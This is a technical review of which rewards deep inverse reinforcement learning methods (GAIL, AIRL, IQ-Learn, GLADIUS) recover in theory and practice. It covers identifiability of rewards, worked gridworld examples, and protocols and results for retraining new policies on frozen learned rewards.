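# Which Rewards Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning Recovers: The Empirical Evidence

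## What inverse reinforcement learning is and why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out the reward an agent pursues from a record of what the agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early paper on the inverse problem in machine learning, described it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

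Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing in practice because people can show a machine how to drive or walk far more easily than they can write a formula for doing it well. A reward might also apply in more situations than a copy of the behaviour would. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot only copies the expert's turns, it has nothing to copy at a junction the expert never passed, whereas learning that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs lets it choose a route anywhere. That advantage depends on recovering the right reward, which the demonstrations alone do not determine.

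### A point, a wall and a goal

A board of six squares is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A wall separates the two columns and leaves a gap only in the top row:

```
B   C
A | G
D | E
```

A point starts in A and has to reach G. The square it occupies is its *state*, s. In each state it picks an *action*, a, which is up, down, left or right. The *dynamics* are the rules that turn a state and an action into the next state, s′. Here they are deterministic, and a move into the wall or the edge leaves the point where it was. In general, they assign probabilities to several next states. One step (s, a, s′) is a *transition*, and the *reward*, r, gives each transition a number, which is 1 for the step that enters G and 0 for every other step. Once in G, the point stays there and earns nothing more.

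A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* of a path is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, the direct route A–B–C–G earns 0.9² = 0.81, while a route that first goes to D and back earns 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. The optimal policy therefore goes up, across and down.

In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes the behaviour of a *demonstrator*, which can be a person or a policy. The algorithm is not given the demonstrator's *true reward* and has to infer a *learned reward* from the behaviour. Experimenters usually train the demonstrator on a reward they know, so that they can compare the learned reward with it.

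### The maximum-entropy demonstrator

Real demonstrators waste steps. A model in which they always take the best action would treat one detour into D as impossible. Most deep methods start from a softer model, due to Brian Ziebart, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive in full. The demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for randomness in its choices. The policy that does this best chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a):

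π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Q is the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. V is a smoothed maximum of Q over the actions, and it also makes the probabilities add up to one. If Q at A is 1 higher for going up than for going down, the point goes up 2.7 times as often as down; if it is 2 higher, 7.4 times as often. Fitting a reward means finding the r that makes the recorded actions most probable.

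Economists derived the same equations independently. In their "dynamic discrete choice" models, the agent always takes the best option, but an unobserved random shock changes each option's payoff. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two models are equivalent, so the economists' older results on what cannot be inferred from behaviour also apply here.

### Why the reward is not unique

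Even an algorithm that knew the demonstrator's policy perfectly could not identify the reward. The ambiguity is about as bad as it could be when the demonstrator always acts optimally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal. A reward that is positive for whatever the demonstrator did and zero for everything else also fits. The maximum-entropy model rules out the constant reward, under which the demonstrator would move at random, but it still allows the reward that merely restates the policy, and several other ambiguities remain.

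**Constants.** Adding 1 to the reward of every step leaves the ranking of paths unchanged if rewards continue forever, including in G, because every path gains the same 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the episode ends at G, the direct route collects 3.52 in total, while a path that never reaches G collects 10 and now ranks higher. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, states that constant shifts are harmless only when the horizon is fixed or something else controls the length of an episode.

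Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of paths, so a strictly optimal demonstrator would behave identically. A maximum-entropy demonstrator would behave differently because, as Gleave and Toyer note, larger rewards make its choices more deterministic and smaller ones make them more random. Changing the assumed amount of noise can offset this effect. For example, doubling both the reward and the weight on the entropy bonus leaves the policy unchanged.

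**Potential-based shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other change except positive linear rescaling is guaranteed to preserve it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later characterised the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

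The three-step route shows how this works. Choose potentials with no meaning at all, say Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 5, Φ(C) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0:

| Step | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 5 = −4.1 | −4.1 |
| C to G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

Anyone who read the last column at face value would conclude that the demonstrator enjoys moving up, dislikes the gap and does not care about the goal. But when the shaping terms are added along the path with their discounts, each intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs:

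[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] + γ²[γΦ(G) − Φ(C)] = γ³Φ(G) − Φ(A)

The sum telescopes, leaving only the terms for the start and end states. Since Φ(G) is zero, the remainder is −Φ(A) = −2, which matches the table's figures (2.5 − 3.69 − 0.81 = −2). The detour through D also starts in A, so it loses the same 2, and the direct route is still better by 0.154. If Φ(G) were not zero and the episode stopped on arrival, the remainder would depend on the length of the path, and routes of different lengths would no longer lose the same amount.

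Shaping also leaves the maximum-entropy demonstrator's policy unchanged. Adding the term lowers both V(s) and Q(s,a), for every action in s, by Φ(s), so Q − V, which determines the policy, stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the likelihood is therefore the same for rewards that differ only by shaping, so more demonstrations or a better optimiser would not help to choose between them.

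How large is the family of rewards that fit? Cao and colleagues give an exact answer for fixed dynamics, discount and noise. Pick any function v of the state, and exactly one reward yields both the observed policy and v as its value function. With the entropy bonus at weight one, that reward is

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The board has six squares with four actions each, so there are 24 unknown rewards. The policy has three independent probabilities per square, 18 in all, which leaves six free numbers, one value v for each square. Setting v to zero everywhere gives r = log π(a|s), where π is the demonstrator's policy. This reward fits the behaviour as well as the true reward does.

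**States the demonstrator never visits.** Adding a constant to a reward, rescaling it or shaping it leaves the optimal policy unchanged when their conditions hold. Gleave and Toyer stress that many other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration contains. For example, twenty recorded trips up, across and down may never enter D or E, in which case any reward there fits the data, provided it does not make the detour attractive from A. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states formally that, with the starting distribution and dynamics fixed, the data identify a reward only up to shaping and changes on sets that the optimal policy visits with probability zero. A neural network will still output rewards for D and E, extrapolated from the squares it trained on. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal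 Demonstrator* (2026) proposes one remedy, a penalty on rewards that make unobserved state–action pairs look optimal.

Richer data can reduce the number of rewards that fit the behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour under two different discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, determines the reward up to an additive constant, as long as the reward is the same in both cases. A typical deep experiment lacks this variation because it has one demonstrator in one environment. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also be enough, under some conditions on the dynamics.

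### How deep methods train

A deep method replaces the table of rewards with a neural network r_θ, whose parameters θ it adjusts to make the demonstrations more probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is a difference of two averages:

E_demonstrator[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ] − E_π[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ]

Here π is the maximum-entropy policy for the current reward. Each update raises the reward on the demonstrator's transitions and lowers it on the transitions that π produces. If π moves the point into D more often than the demonstrator does, the reward for entering D falls. The updates stop when the two averages agree.

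The second average takes more computation because it requires π. The original approach fully solves for the best policy under the current reward, takes one gradient step on θ, and repeats. On six squares this takes very little computation, since iterating the equations for Q and V gives the policy. On a simulated robot with unknown dynamics, every reward update requires a complete reinforcement-learning run, which Gleave and Toyer call "extremely expensive". If one run took an hour and the reward needed a thousand updates, training would take about six weeks.

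The alternative is to keep a single policy, the *co-trained policy*, and train it only a little after each reward update. In guided cost learning (2016), importance sampling justifies this shortcut by reweighting the co-trained policy's trajectories to stand in for those of the optimal policy. The co-trained policy then does not have to be optimal, and a few steps of reinforcement learning per update can be enough. Adversarial methods also alternate between two updates. They first take a training step on a *discriminator*, a classifier that tells the demonstrator's transitions from the co-trained policy's, and then train the policy for a step on a reward computed from the discriminator's output. The best-known examples are generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which leaves the discriminator unrestricted, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which structures it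 so that a reward can be extracted from it. Interleaving became usual because it replaces thousands of reinforcement-learning runs with one long run, and Gammelli and colleagues now present the alternating loop as the general pattern of most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms.

The saving weakens the link between the final reward and the demonstrator. Without importance weights, the gradient above is correct only while the co-trained policy stays close to the optimum for the current reward. Unless the method keeps old samples, regions the policy abandoned early in training also drop out of the second average, and later updates can change the reward there by accident. Similarly, Kang points out that AIRL's guarantees assume that the policy already matches the demonstrator and that the discriminator is optimal. If the policy doesn't match, the discriminator's output describes the current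 policy rather than the demonstrator. A learned reward has *policy dependence* if it is right only for behaviour close to the co-trained policy's.

### Imitation, retraining and transfer

Whether such a method has worked can mean three different things, and experiments test them separately.

*Does the co-trained policy imitate well?* Experimenters run the policy and score it by the true reward. It can score well even if the algorithm has not recovered that reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) acknowledged this about their own algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writing that its policy performs close to the expert even though "we may never recover the expert's reward function". Good imitation is even weaker evidence of recovery when policy and reward training are interleaved, because the policy learns from a long succession of rewards and the last one may lack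 information that the policy learned from earlier ones.

*Retraining* tests whether the learned reward can train a new policy in the same environment. The reward is frozen, a freshly initialised policy is trained on that reward alone, and the result is scored by the true reward. Early in training, the new policy makes mistakes that the co-trained policy stopped making long before the reward reached its final form, such as entering D and pushing against walls on the board. A low score can mean that the reward is wrong or that the search is hard. The shaping theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but not that a learning algorithm will find it easily.

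*Does it train a new policy in a changed environment?* For Cao and colleagues, the reason to learn a reward is to predict what agents will do in other settings, which imitating them in the current one cannot do. Suppose the gap in the wall moves from the top row to the bottom, so that the best route now runs through D and E. Suppose also that the learned reward is the true one shaped by the value function of the old optimal policy. On the old board, every best action earns exactly 0 under this reward and every other action earns less, so a new policy that maximises it goes straight to the goal.

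If the network stores that reward by state and action, as many do, a push to the right from B still earns 0 on the new board, although the point only bumps into the wall. Going down from A still earns −0.154. The shaping no longer cancels, because the stored numbers assume transitions that no longer happen. The best policy for this reward on the new board steps up to B and pushes against the wall for ever. This problem is called *dynamics dependence*, because the reward is right only under the transition rules in which the algorithm learned it.

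## What reward each algorithm should end with

A learned reward can depend on the policy or the dynamics even when training has gone as intended. Interpreting tests of a learned reward therefore requires knowing what the algorithm would return with unlimited demonstrations, perfect optimisation and networks able to represent any function. GAIL would return a constant, and the basic form of AIRL would return the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. Methods that derive the reward from a Q-function would return a reward that depends on a penalty term or an extra assumption.

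### GAIL: a constant

Write p_E(s,a) for the share of its time that the demonstrator spends in state s taking action a, and p_π(s,a) for the co-trained policy's share. Both give later steps less weight, according to the discount factor, and sum to one. GAIL's discriminator D(s,a) estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the demonstrator, when half the pairs come from each source. Its training maximises

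E_demonstrator[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)]

An unrestricted discriminator can take a different value at every pair, so each pair is a separate problem: choose D to maximise p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D). The derivative is zero when p_E/D = p_π/(1 − D), which gives

D(s,a) = p_E(s,a) / (p_E(s,a) + p_π(s,a))

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also proves the result pointwise. Some papers, including *An Adversarial Imitation Click Model for Information Retrieval* (2021), give the label 1 to the policy's samples instead of the demonstrator's, which swaps D and 1 − D.

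A common reward for the policy is log D − log(1 − D). When the discriminator D is optimal, this equals log(p_E/p_π), the *log-ratio reward*, which is positive wherever the demonstrator goes more often than the policy. GAIL's original reward, −log(1 − D), then equals log(1 + p_E/p_π), which increases with the same ratio but is never negative.

Once the policy matches the demonstrator, p_π = p_E and D is 1/2 everywhere. The log-ratio reward is then 0 for every pair, and the original GAIL reward is log 2, about 0.69. Training is meant to reach this point. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) shows that, with an optimal discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_π and p_E (less an entropy bonus), and that divergence is zero only when the two are equal. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,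 conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

Choosing another f-divergence does not help. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) explains that the optimal discriminator for any f-divergence is a function of the ratio p_E/p_π. When the policy matches the expert, that ratio is 1 everywhere, so the discriminator is constant.

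### What the discriminator rewards before a match

Consider a new toy world with only two states, A and B, unrelated to the squares on the board. The demonstrator spends 0.8 of its time in A and 0.2 in B, and the discriminator takes only the state as input. The optimal discriminator depends on how the learner, meaning the co-trained policy, divides its time:

| Learner's time in A / B | D in A | D in B | Log-ratio reward in A | Log-ratio reward in B |
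|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.67 | −0.12 | 0.69 |

When the learner divides its time equally, A has a higher reward than B. If the learner overshoots and spends 0.9 of its time in A, B has the higher reward, although the demonstrator has not changed. Each row is a sensible correction for its learner, but none describes the demonstrator's goal. A new policy trained to maximise the first reward would always stay in A, and one trained on the last would always stay in B.

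In practice, training stops when the policy nearly matches the expert. The discriminator then retains only small differences between them, whose signs depend on the last overshoot and on sampling noise. Experimenters have measured this policy dependence by comparing discriminators from different stages of training.

### AIRL: the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy

In the unrestricted form of AIRL, Fu and colleagues combine a learned function f with the co-trained policy's own action probability, which is known:

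D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The training objective is the same as before, so the optimal D is too, as long as f can take any value. Equating the two expressions for the odds D/(1 − D) gives

exp f(s,a) / π(a|s) = p_E(s,a) / p_π(s,a)

The share of time in a state–action pair is the share of time in the state multiplied by the probability of the action there, so p_π(s,a) = p_π(s) π(a|s), and likewise for the demonstrator. The co-trained policy's action probability cancels, leaving

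f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(p_E(s)/p_π(s))

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. When the two policies match, the second term vanishes and f = log π_E. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, log π_E(a|s) is Q(s,a) − V(s), known as the *advantage*: the value of the action relative to the smoothed value of the state.

AIRL trains its policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π. When the policy matches the expert, this reward is zero everywhere, as in GAIL. However, AIRL stores f separately from the policy term, so an experimenter can freeze f and still have a reward that distinguishes good actions from bad.

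Retraining on f should reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the original environment if the new policy receives the same entropy bonus that the derivation assumes, because log π_E is one of the rewards that Cao and colleagues show fit the behaviour (the one with v = 0). Without the bonus, a new policy would choose the demonstrator's most probable actions and head for states where the demonstrator's choices are most predictable.

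But the reward contains very little information about goals. Kang points out that log π_E is the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which economists already estimated directly from recorded choices. Ordinary supervised learning to predict the next action would, at its optimum, yield the same information.

Fu and colleagues call the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward, because its value for each action depends on what the optimal policy would do in the training environment. They checked this in a random environment with 16 states and four actions, where actions earned a reward in only one state. AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead of the true reward when its learned reward could depend on the action. Their remedy was the decomposed form of AIRL, which learns a state-only reward and a separate shaping term.

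In theory, GAIL ends with a constant reward and AIRL with log π_E, but this difference does not show up in their imitation scores. On the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Fu and colleagues measured average returns of 1,358.7 for GAIL and 1,238.6 for AIRL with a state–action reward. On the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, GAIL scored 1,642.8 and AIRL 1,839.8. They considered these differences in return negligible.

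The target reward also depends on whether the algorithm classifies single steps or whole trajectories. An earlier proposal, GAN-GCL, classifies whole trajectories, and at its optimum the learned function gives a trajectory's total reward plus a constant. Fu and colleagues moved to single steps because the trajectory version learned poorly, scoring −670.7 on the Half-Cheetah. Kang explains that AIRL's discriminator is a local substitute that does not follow exactly from the trajectory classifier, because an exact classifier for one transition would have to account for every history that could lead to it.

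### Is AIRL adversarial?

Fu and colleagues justified AIRL by arguing that training its discriminator follows the maximum-likelihood gradient of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Arenz and Neumann show that the discriminator and maximum-likelihood gradients coincide only if the co-trained policy is already optimal for the current reward and matches the demonstrator, so the argument cannot explain how AIRL reaches that point.

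They also argue that AIRL is not a typical adversarial method. In an adversarial game, the discriminator stays fixed while the policy trains. The fixed reward would be f − log π̃, where π̃ is the policy that produced the discriminator's samples. AIRL's policy instead maximises f − log π, where π is the policy being updated, so part of the discriminator changes as the policy trains.

Their alternative derivation starts from the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p_π/p_E) over the policy's own steps. It is large when the policy often does things that the demonstrator rarely does. Minimising it directly would mean maximising a reward that changes with every change to π. Arenz and Neumann therefore keep π̃ fixed in the ratio and maximise

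J(π) = E_π[log(p_E/p_π̃) + log π̃ − log π]

The first two terms together are called the lower-bound reward, which equals AIRL's f by the algebra above. The third term is the entropy bonus. AIRL's policy step is therefore ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on a reward that stays fixed during the update. The difference log π̃ − log π also acts as a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. After each step, the algorithm refits f using samples from the new policy.

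Arenz and Neumann conclude that AIRL is better seen as a non-adversarial method. They argue that any improvement in J also reduces the divergence from the demonstrator, however large the policy update, whereas adversarial methods need small updates. When the policy matches the demonstrator, the lower-bound reward is log π_E, and a policy that maximises this reward plus the entropy bonus reproduces the demonstrator.

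This reward is "not specific to the current policy" in how it ranks actions within a state, but comparisons between states still depend on the learner until the policies match. In the two-state world, suppose each action chooses the next state and the demonstrator chooses A with probability 0.8 in both states. In each state, f for choosing A then exceeds f for choosing B by log 0.8 − log 0.2 ≈ 1.39, whatever the learner does. The learner's behaviour affects only the state term log(p_E(s)/p_π̃(s)), which takes the same values as the log-ratio rewards in the table above.

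The claim about large updates, however, fails a direct check. Expanding the logarithms gives

−KL(p_π ‖ p_E) = J(π) − KL(p_π(s) ‖ p_π̃(s))

The last term measures how far the update has shifted the time spent in each state. It is never negative, so J is an upper bound on the quantity to be maximised, not a lower bound. The error comes from the derivation's penalty for departing from π̃, which includes a factor of 1 − γ that is absent from the KL divergence between whole trajectories.

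Suppose, for example, that γ = 0.9, episodes start in A with probability 0.8, and the learner spends 90% of its time in A. The policy that maximises J then chooses A only 66% of the time. J rises from −0.083 to 0.093, but the divergence from the demonstrator also rises, from 0.083 to 0.099. Updates must therefore be small enough that the state distribution shifts negligibly. The result that f = log π_E when the learner matches the demonstrator does not depend on the faulty step.

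Practice also departs from the theory in how accurately it estimates the ratio p_E/p_π̃. Arenz and Neumann assume an exact estimate, which they call a very strong assumption, although adversarial theory usually makes it as well. In practice, the discriminator gets only a few updates per round, because a fully trained one separates the policy from the demonstrator with a sharp boundary when they visit different regions, which can leave the policy with almost no gradient.

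Arenz and Neumann encountered this problem with an offline algorithm they derived from the same framework. On the Half-Cheetah, it used 1,000 Q-function updates and 10,000 policy updates per round, while ValueDICE, an adversarial method, used five Q-function updates and one policy update. With this many updates, their algorithm failed to learn from a randomly initialised policy, so they first trained the policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.

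The state term also does not vanish if the policy network cannot match the demonstrator, for instance because it can represent only a Gaussian distribution over actions while the demonstrator switches between two distinct actions. Where the demonstrations or the policy's samples provide data, a real AIRL run should therefore return log π_E plus a state term left over from the last policy. Elsewhere, f is whatever the network extrapolates, with no guarantee that it takes this form.

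### Rewards read from a Q-function

IQ-Learn avoids the discriminator altogether. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train a single network for Q. Both the policy and V follow from Q as in the maximum-entropy model, and the reward comes from rearranging the equation for Q:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

For fixed dynamics, every Q corresponds to exactly one reward. The method raises this reward on the demonstrator's steps, lowers the value of the starting states, and penalizes the size of the reward. A common penalty is the average of r²/(4α) over the demonstrator's steps, so a larger α makes the penalty weaker.

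Kang shows that the first two parts together equal the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves this average unchanged but changes the reward by a shaping term. Only the penalty determines which of the many rewards that fit is selected, and Kang stresses that this is a preference built into the method, not evidence about the true reward.

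The squared penalty also prevents the learned policy from matching the demonstrator's exactly. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to r to zero gives r = 2α(1 − p_π/p_E). If the policies matched exactly, the reward would be zero everywhere and its maximum-entropy policy would act at random. The learned policy therefore differs from the demonstrator's, but the difference shrinks as the penalty weakens. As the penalty approaches zero, IQ-Learn should return, of all the rewards that explain the behaviour, the one with the smallest mean square on the demonstrator's steps.

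The table compares these targets in the two-state world, again with γ = 0.9 and episodes that start in A with probability 0.8. The last row shows GLADIUS, a related method that must be given one action's reward in advance, here 0 for choosing B.

| Method | In A, choose A | In A, choose B | In B, choose A | In B, choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL (log-ratio) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AIRL, unrestricted | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
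| IQ-Learn, very weak squared penalty | 0.29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −1.16 |
| GLADIUS, choosing B worth 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |

The rewards in the last three rows explain the demonstrator's behaviour equally well and differ only by shaping. AIRL and GLADIUS place the reward entirely on choosing A, while IQ-Learn places part of it on being in A, because spreading the reward makes its squared values smaller.

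Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn, given a single demonstration on a simulated humanoid, scored 5,227, close to the demonstrator's 5,313 and far above GAIL's 233. On the Hopper, a one-legged robot, its learned reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. The demonstrations alone do not select this reward over its shaped alternatives, so the high correlation also depends on the penalty favoring a reward similar to the Hopper's true one. The result may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

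Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to transfer. In practice they compute a reward for each transition as Q(s,a) − γV(s′). This can be split into two parts:

[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + [V(s) − γV(s′)]

The first part is the old advantage, and training a new policy on it with the entropy bonus recovers the old policy under any dynamics. The second part is shaping with potential −V. It uses the next state that actually occurs, so it doesn't affect the optimal policy even if the dynamics change.

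The same happens without entropy on the six-square board once the gap has moved. Moving right from B still has its old value of 0.9, which equals V(B), so each push against the wall earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09. Going up from A and then pushing against the wall forever earns a total of 0.81, while the correct new route through D and E earns 0.59.

Garg and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model on the output of the Q-function. Averaging over next states under the old dynamics would give this model a single value for each state and action. The model would still include whatever shaping the penalty selected, computed from the old transitions, so it would transfer reliably only if that shaping were harmless.

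With several agents, a recovered reward can also depend on the other agents' behavior. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) describes how to fit a separate Q-function for each agent from its own observations and actions, and reconstruct a local reward from it. For each agent, the other agents are part of the dynamics, so replacing a teammate could invalidate that agent's reward even if the physical environment stayed the same.

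GLADIUS, which Kang and co-workers introduced in 2025, removes the ambiguity by assuming that the experimenter already knows the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. In a classic economic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. The demonstrator's choices determine the differences between Q-values within each state, and the anchor determines their overall level. Together they determine the reward of every action in the states the demonstrator visits, even if the reward depends on the action as well as the state.

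GLADIUS also corrects a bias that arises when the dynamics are random. An algorithm that squares Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − γV(s′) using a single recorded next state adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the intended error, and more data does not remove this excess. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average of V(s′) and uses that prediction to subtract the excess. The correction is unnecessary under deterministic dynamics because the variance is zero.

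All of this relies on the assumed reward for the anchor being right. In the two-state world, choosing B might actually earn 1 in state A and 0 in state B. An algorithm that assumed 0 in both states would still reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, but the reward it recovered would again differ from the true one by a shaping term.

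## Training a new policy on the frozen reward

In practice, GAIL and AIRL training stops before reaching the rewards that theory predicts, so the learned reward network may be more or less useful than the theory suggests. Training a new policy only on the frozen network's reward measures how useful the network is.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the "rollout method" and trace it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning, but published studies often omit it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, note that research on rewards learned from human preferences has mostly scored the policy trained alongside the reward. The closest precedent they cite is an Atari experiment that Borja Ibarz and colleagues described in half a page in 2018.

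### The protocol and what each step can hide

The experimenter first freezes the reward, fixing both the network's weights and any averages built into its output. The reward's scale does not change which policy is best, but McKinney and colleagues note that a suitable learning rate depends on it, so a correct reward on an unfamiliar scale can train a policy badly. In their tests on a simulated robot, they therefore rescaled the frozen network's output during retraining.

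An adversarial reward keeps changing until training ends, so experimenters must also choose which version to freeze, and the last may not be the best. Those who know the true reward can try several checkpoints, or run the whole algorithm several times, and keep whichever does best. Someone who has only demonstrations can't select this way, so scores obtained by such selection overstate what they should expect.

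The next step is to train a new policy from random weights, because the co-trained policy's weights would carry over skills learned from earlier versions of the reward. Using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and settings makes the comparison cleaner, but changing them makes the test harder and often more realistic, since one reason to keep a reward is to train a more capable agent on it later. With AIRL, the new policy also needs to be trained with the entropy bonus assumed in log π_E.

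The new policy then trains until its score stops improving, which takes longer with some rewards than with others. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes effective retraining, which eventually produces a good policy, from efficient retraining, which does so quickly. Shaping the reward can make retraining far more or less efficient without changing whether it is effective. With deterministic dynamics, a reward shaped by the optimal value function lets a policy act well by looking one step ahead, whereas an unshaped reward may require it to plan over hundreds of steps. The usual training objectives don't favor either reward over the other, so an experimenter who stops early may reject a correct reward because the policy learns slowly from it.

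Reporting the best score along the learning curve, instead of the final one, introduces the opposite error, because it can overstate how good a reward is. *TAD* (2026) describes adversarial training of a robot-control policy already trained by supervised learning on a teacher's trajectories. In one run, random noise replaced the discriminator's reward, and success in sampled rollouts peaked at 42%. Since noise can produce such a peak, a similar peak is poor evidence that any reward is good. Two runs with discriminator rewards scored about 26%, but in a different kind of evaluation, so the comparison doesn't show that noise is the better reward.

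Finally, the experimenter scores the new policy by the true reward. One of the main objections Gleave and colleagues raise against the method is that a low score can come from either a bad learned reward or a failed policy search. Measuring how much learned reward the new policy collects helps to identify the cause. If it collects less than the demonstrator's own trajectories do, the search has failed, because it missed behaviour that the learned reward rates more highly. If it collects more but still scores low on the true reward, the learned reward is at fault.

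The new policy's score is easier to interpret alongside three others. The co-trained policy's score shows whether imitation succeeded at all, and the demonstrator's score shows the performance it was meant to match. The score of a policy trained on the true reward, with the same algorithm and budget, shows how well the optimiser works when the reward is correct. Without this last control, readers may blame the reward for poor performance caused by a weak optimiser. A weak optimiser can also make a bad reward look good. If the reward network wrongly assigns high reward to states that are hard to reach, a policy that explores too little to reach them won't exploit the error.

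Even a high score in the test environment is little evidence that the learned reward will work in other environments. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. A new policy trained on this reward still goes to A, so the mistake has no visible effect until A becomes unreachable. They also constructed two rewards for a small grid that share a best route as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay clear of a cliff with a penalty of 4.

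In this protocol, both learning the reward and training the new policy on it involve randomness. Training ten policies on one learned reward gives a good estimate of that reward's quality, but it doesn't show what reward another run of the same algorithm would have produced.

### AIRL's rewards in PointMaze

The clearest published result comes from PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained the demonstrator on the true reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and gave AIRL 100,000 time steps of its behaviour. They ran AIRL five times with a state-only reward and five times with a reward that also depends on the action, and kept the run of each version with the highest true return. They then trained nine new PPO policies on each frozen reward for a million steps.

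For comparison, they learned two further rewards from richer data. One came from regression on the true reward of each transition. The other came from preferences between pairs of short trajectory segments, based on which segment had the higher true reward. Neither method used a co-trained policy. The last row of the table shows Mirage, a reward they designed by hand to be wrong in one place. Returns closer to zero are better.

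| Reward | Co-trained policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state–action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL's co-trained policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on AIRL's learned rewards in the same maze did far worse. Choosing between the two versions of AIRL by their co-trained policies' scores would have selected the state–action version, which had the worse reward.

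A generally weak optimiser is unlikely to explain the state–action reward's poor result, since PPO with the same settings solved the maze when it had the true reward. Chance in retraining is also an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval for the state–action reward (−31.7 to −29.9) doesn't overlap the one for the true reward (−6.04 to −4.46). The intervals for the rewards learned from labels and preferences do overlap the true reward's, so the experiment gives no reason to rank those three.

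Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards are reasonable on the transitions the co-trained policy takes but fail on the different transitions a policy takes when it learns from scratch. On the six-square board, a small error can cause this policy dependence. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it adds 0.1 for each step that ends in D, a square the co-trained policy no longer visits. The direct route to G still earns 0.81, but stepping down into D and pushing against the wall forever earns 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. A new policy that optimises this reward well will settle in D and score zero by the true reward, while the co-trained policy, which learned the direct route earlier, still scores 0.81.

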